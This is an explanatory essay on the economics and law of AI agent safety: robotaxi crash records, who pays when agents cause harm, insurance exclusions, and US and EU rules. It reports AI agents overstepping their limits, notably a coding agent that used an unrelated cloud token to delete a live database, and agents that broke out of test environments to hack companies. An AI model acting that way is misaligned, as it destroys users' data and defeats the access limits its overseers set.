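A cleaner test would compare two equally capable models with different safety records, or offer customers the same model with and without a safeguard at different prices. The nearest example is automatic review in Claude Code, where Anthropic covers the cost of the feature on several plans. It may have doubted that those users would pay, or expected the feature to attract more users. Still, Anthropic's success makes it unlikely that a reputation for caution drives most customers away.

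### A comparison with driverless cars

Driverless taxis are also autonomous systems sold to the public, and they have a longer safety record than agents. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expanded slowly. It drove autonomously on freeways for years before offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. A year later it was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

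Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. An independent study of 50 million miles also favors Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for people (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026) attributes the finding to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so past results may not apply to its current cars. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be far safer than people to expand.

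Despite that record, California regulators barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California's order didn't apply there, so Waymo apparently thought another incident could hurt it more than losing those rides. It had also paused freeway rides nationwide after similar incidents in May and brought them back gradually from late July.

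Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expanded more aggressively. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

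Tesla has tried to limit the cost of each car by relying mainly on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and laser sensors. Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it. If riders and regulators accept a cheaper system, Tesla could undercut Waymo, much as a cheap AI agent can undercut a monitored one.

Waymo grew while Cruise shut down, which shows that a careful company can outlast a hastier rival. This is weak evidence about what riders will pay for safety, because Cruise lost its permits before riders had much chance to abandon it. Waymo could also be patient because Alphabet could fund years of losses.

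Software agents face less of this discipline. A car crash usually happens in public and leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report, whereas an agent can corrupt records or leak data for months before anyone notices. Agents also have no equivalent of crashes per mile, which gives the public a simple way to compare driverless cars with human drivers. California can take a driverless car off its freeways by restricting a permit, but a company generally needs no permit to use an agent on its customer database. Someone injured in a robotaxi crash can usually identify the company that operates the car and make a claim against it, while a person harmed by a software agent may first have to find out whose agent it was, and then whether the developer or the company using it has to pay.

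## Who pays when an agent does harm, and whether common rules spread the cost

How much a safety constraint saves a company depends on s, the share of an agent's harm that the company bears. Courts can raise that share by making the company compensate others for the harm. Insurance can lower it, or replace it with regular premiums that are lower for careful companies. Rules that bind every competitor instead reduce the number of customers a company loses to rivals that skip the constraint.

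### One deletion, several possible payers

Several companies had a part in the PocketOS accident. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem in a staging environment, where programmers test changes. The agent found an access token for the cloud provider in a file unrelated to its task, and then deleted the storage volume holding the live database.

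Anthropic trained the model, and Anysphere built the agent around it. PocketOS chose to use the agent and left the token where the agent could access it. PocketOS's customers, which are car rental companies, suffered the outage. An insurer might also have had to pay, depending on the policy.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a deletion like this costs the business using the agent $400,000 and its customers $600,000.

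| What happens afterwards | Model developer | Agent builder | Business | Insurer | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody claims compensation | $0 | $0 | $400,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| The business compensates its customers | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The same, but an insurer covers all except $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| No insurance, and a court divides the loss by fault | $100,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |

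The harm is $1 million in every row, but the business's share varies from 10% to 100%. The last row is the only one in which the two developers have a financial reason to prevent the next deletion.

A contract can reduce what the agent's builder owes. Software sellers often cap their liability to a customer at the fees the customer has paid. If the business pays $5,000 a year for its agent and the cap is one year's fees, the builder owes it $5,000 instead of $300,000. The car rental firms never signed that contract, so the cap doesn't bind them, but US courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for purely financial losses when the victim never dealt with it.

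### Blaming the agent

A company might try to avoid paying by arguing that the agent acted on its own. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was effectively responsible for its own statements, according to Startups Magazine's *Agentic AI is a startup advantage, until it isn’t*. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline liable. The award was only about C$800, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

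*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results and rejected the defense that users could check the answers themselves. Neither the chatbot nor the summaries took actions with tools, so the two rulings do not settle how courts will divide the blame for an autonomous agent.

Since January 1, 2026, California law has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording would cover a model developer, an agent's builder and the business using it. But under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted. In a case like PocketOS, the developers could still point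 to the exposed token, and the business could point to the agent's use of it.

Developers may find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm an agent does. Monroy suggests in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. After the break-ins of summer 2026, a developer can hardly say that nobody expected an agent to leave its test environment.

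### How much care is enough

Most accident law asks whether somebody was careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the state's general rule this way: people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand turned the idea into a formula. A person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In the terms of the affordability condition, leaving out delay, that is

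k < Δp × H

which is also the test for whether society gains. Monitoring that costs $0.20 per complaint and prevents $0.90 of expected harm passes easily.

The alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it was careful. The table below uses the earlier figures, with an expected loss of $1.00 per complaint without monitoring and $0.10 with it. It assumes the whole loss falls on other people, who always sue and collect in full.

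| Legal rule | Company pays without monitoring | Company pays with monitoring | Monitoring saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Carelessness, and the court expects monitoring | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Carelessness, but the court doesn't expect monitoring | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.90 |

Either negligence or strict liability can make monitoring worthwhile. A negligence rule works only if the court knows which safeguards a company should have used, and that is hard to judge when the cost of a safeguard can fall from over 20% to about 1% in a year. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for ways to prevent the last $0.10 of harm. But it may keep useful agents off the market if their developers can't pass on the cost of accidents they couldn't have prevented.

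In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether carelessness is an adequate test for liability when agents do harm. Under that test, some victims will have nobody to sue if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger to outsiders.

### The gap in American law

The US government prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate." Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports doubts that current law makes them liable. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent breaks in without instructions. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did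 it.

The Hugging Face break-in raised the same problem. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer. The victim of such a break-in has no contract with the developer, so it can't claim under a warranty either.

Two proposals in Congress would make AI developers liable for harm their systems cause. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc says developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability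 for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party, which makes quick passage unlikely.

### What changes in Europe on December 9

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries have until December 9, 2026, to put into national law, treats software as a product. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand counts as the manufacturer and is liable for defects without proof of fault. It can't use a contract clause to avoid paying the victim.

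The directive covers physical injury, psychological harm and the destruction of data that people don't use for work, but not purely financial losses. A manufacturer could therefore be liable under the directive if its agent wiped a family's photographs, but not if it wiped a company's customer database. The directive also wouldn't help a customer if the furniture shop's agent wrongly refused them a refund, though ordinary contract law might.

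Many of the harms agents can do are financial. On October 13, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. That puts the cost on customers, who choose the agent but probably know less about its safety than its developer does.

The European Commission withdrew an earlier proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have addressed claims based on fault. The agent incidents of 2026 have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist parties disagree about bringing the rules back.

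### Harm that liability cannot reach

Even a perfect liability law can't make a company pay more than it has, or make it pay when nobody can trace the harm to it. If A is the most the company can pay, including its insurance, and t is the chance that a victim identifies it and wins, then for harm to outsiders larger than A

s = t × A / H

If a small developer with $10 million causes $100 million of harm and has an even chance of avoiding liability, it will pay for 5% of the harm on average. That is well below the 22% at which the monitoring in the earlier example becomes worthwhile. A company worth a trillion dollars could pay for almost any ordinary accident, so for the largest laboratories, limited assets matter mainly in a catastrophe.

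Agent identities and logs that investigators can trust raise t in the formula, and compulsory insurance raises A. Courts could also double the damages when half of all offenders escape, but this would not help against a company that can't pay the original amount. If the damage from a catastrophe would exceed any company's assets and any insurer's reserves, governments have to require the precaution itself.

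### What insurers will cover

Until recently, most business insurance policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, a situation coverage lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to the period when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies, and they are now doing the same for AI.

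In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. It removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, including text and code that a model produces. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August 2,369 records of such exclusions were in force and no state-approved product replaced the lost cover. General liability policies mainly cover injuries, physical damage and offenses such as libel, so a business that lost a database would more often claim on a cyber or professional policy.

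Insurers have little history from which to estimate losses, and Lyons adds that AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. If accidents are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the shops use the same model and one bad update would affect them all, the average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. It then needs far more capital and has to charge higher premiums to cover the cost of holding it.

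Insurance can strengthen or weaken a shop's incentive to be careful. A shop that bears half the harm in the monitoring example expects to lose $0.50 per complaint without monitoring and $0.05 with it. If an insurer covers the loss and charges every shop the same premium, monitoring saves the shop nothing. If the insurer instead charges $0.50 per complaint without monitoring and $0.05 with it, monitoring saves the shop $0.45, as it would without insurance. The premium may work better than the risk of a lawsuit, because an overconfident manager can ignore the chance of a rare accident but still has to pay the premium every month.

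An insurer can offer that discount only if it can check what the shop does. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor has raised $10 million, which would cover ten losses like the deletion in the first table unless larger insurers share the risk. Existing security checklists may not help much, since the same article reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Erin Kenneally, whom Hinton interviewed, runs a company that aims to sell insurers better evidence.

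An insurance exclusion makes the business bear the loss itself, which should make it more careful. But Kenneally says most companies that have lost cover don't know it, and a company can't respond to a risk it thinks is insured. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If an uninsured company then fails, the people it harmed are left to bear the loss.

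### Rules that bind every competitor

In an earlier example, monitoring cost the shop $0.20 per complaint plus $0.30 in business lost to delay, and saved it $0.45. Suppose $0.20 of that lost business came from customers who left for faster shops. If every shop has to monitor its agent, those customers have no faster shop to go to. Monitoring then costs the shop $0.30 per complaint, less than the $0.45 it saves, so the shop gains by complying. A shop that bears only a tenth of the harm saves $0.09, so it will comply only if inspections and fines force it to.

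The strictest American laws apply to large model developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both require these developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A deleted customer database falls far below that threshold, so these laws will do little about everyday accidents with agents. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, so publicity probably deters a leading laboratory more than the fine does.

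The EU's AI Act is more relevant to the furniture shop. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Since then, companies have had to tell people in the EU when they are dealing with an AI system, so an agent that writes to European customers can't pose as an employee. The Act's heavier duties, including risk management and human oversight, apply to high-risk uses such as hiring. They would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that handles furniture complaints.

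Those duties would have begun in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and August 2028 for the others, mainly AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The duties have not changed, but until they take effect, a company that already pays employees to oversee its hiring agent competes with companies that don't yet have to.

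Developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign must name who oversees, manages and checks the most serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company loses less by setting aside computing power for safety if its rivals have to do the same.

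### The White House accord and Amodei's proposal

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The internal controls should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The agreement is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws might follow (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

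Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start". As in a coordination game, the accord could help companies that would be careful if they expected the others to be. But the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals won't necessarily see the results, and a signatory that breaks its commitments faces no fine.

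Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, and in November he set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace of frontier development generally. The last two deal most directly with the disadvantage of acting alone. In the small contest between two firms, both did better if each put only 10% of its effort into speed, but each also had a reason to cheat. An enforceable speed limit would remove the option to cheat.

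The proposal would leave liability in place. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and says that complying with the new law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. Both think a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

### What compliance costs, and who bears it

The best-known estimates of compliance costs come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. It estimated that compliance for a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, together 5% to 9% of the system's price. The company using the system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These forecasts were made before language-model agents were on the market, and agents may need more or less oversight.

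The disclosure laws probably cost a large laboratory little compared with monitoring or a pause. OpenAI (2026) published a single governance framework that covers both California's law and the EU code and applies policies the company already had.

Small companies have more reason to worry, because a rule with a fixed cost, like the isolation in the earlier example, might add $10 per task for a small company but only $0.10 for a large one. If the large company sets the market price, it can pass on its $0.10, but the small one can't raise its price by $10 without losing customers. A cost incurred on every task, such as $0.20 for monitoring, affects both companies equally, and buyers pay most of it.

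One reply is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. It would also link fines to global revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a fine of even 1% would be $500 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But these thresholds also exempt small companies that build risky agents on somebody else's model, so controlling the risk from those companies depends more on liability and insurance.

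### Rivals abroad

A national rule doesn't bind foreign competitors, and Bessent has used China as a reason not to pause. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* accepts that any practical plan to slow AI needs a policy on China, and describes two. The United States could hold back Chinese development by restricting chip exports and protecting its models from copying, or it could negotiate limits that both countries follow. Amodei wants to do both, and argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. His argument depends on the size of that lead. A rule that delays American companies by two months would leave them ahead if their lead is six months, but behind if it is one month.

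The objection is much weaker for agents that companies sell or use. A Chinese developer that sells an agent in the EU has to follow the AI Act. California's ban on blaming the AI also covers any business that used the AI, so an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers can't escape a claim by arguing that the model acted autonomously. But if the company has to pay damages, it may have trouble recovering any of the money from a developer in China.

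### Public requests and private lobbying

The technology industry has also opposed rules that would bind all its members equally. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill that became California's ban on blaming the AI. They probably wanted to keep a defense that could save their members money. Fear of less careful rivals can't explain their opposition, because the ban gives no competitor in a California court an advantage.

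A trade group's members may not all share its position, and some companies have supported rules that apply to themselves. Anthropic backed several state disclosure laws and proposed fines that would hit its own revenue. But Amodei's reasonable-care standard is easier on developers than Trahan's draft, which would make Anthropic pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.
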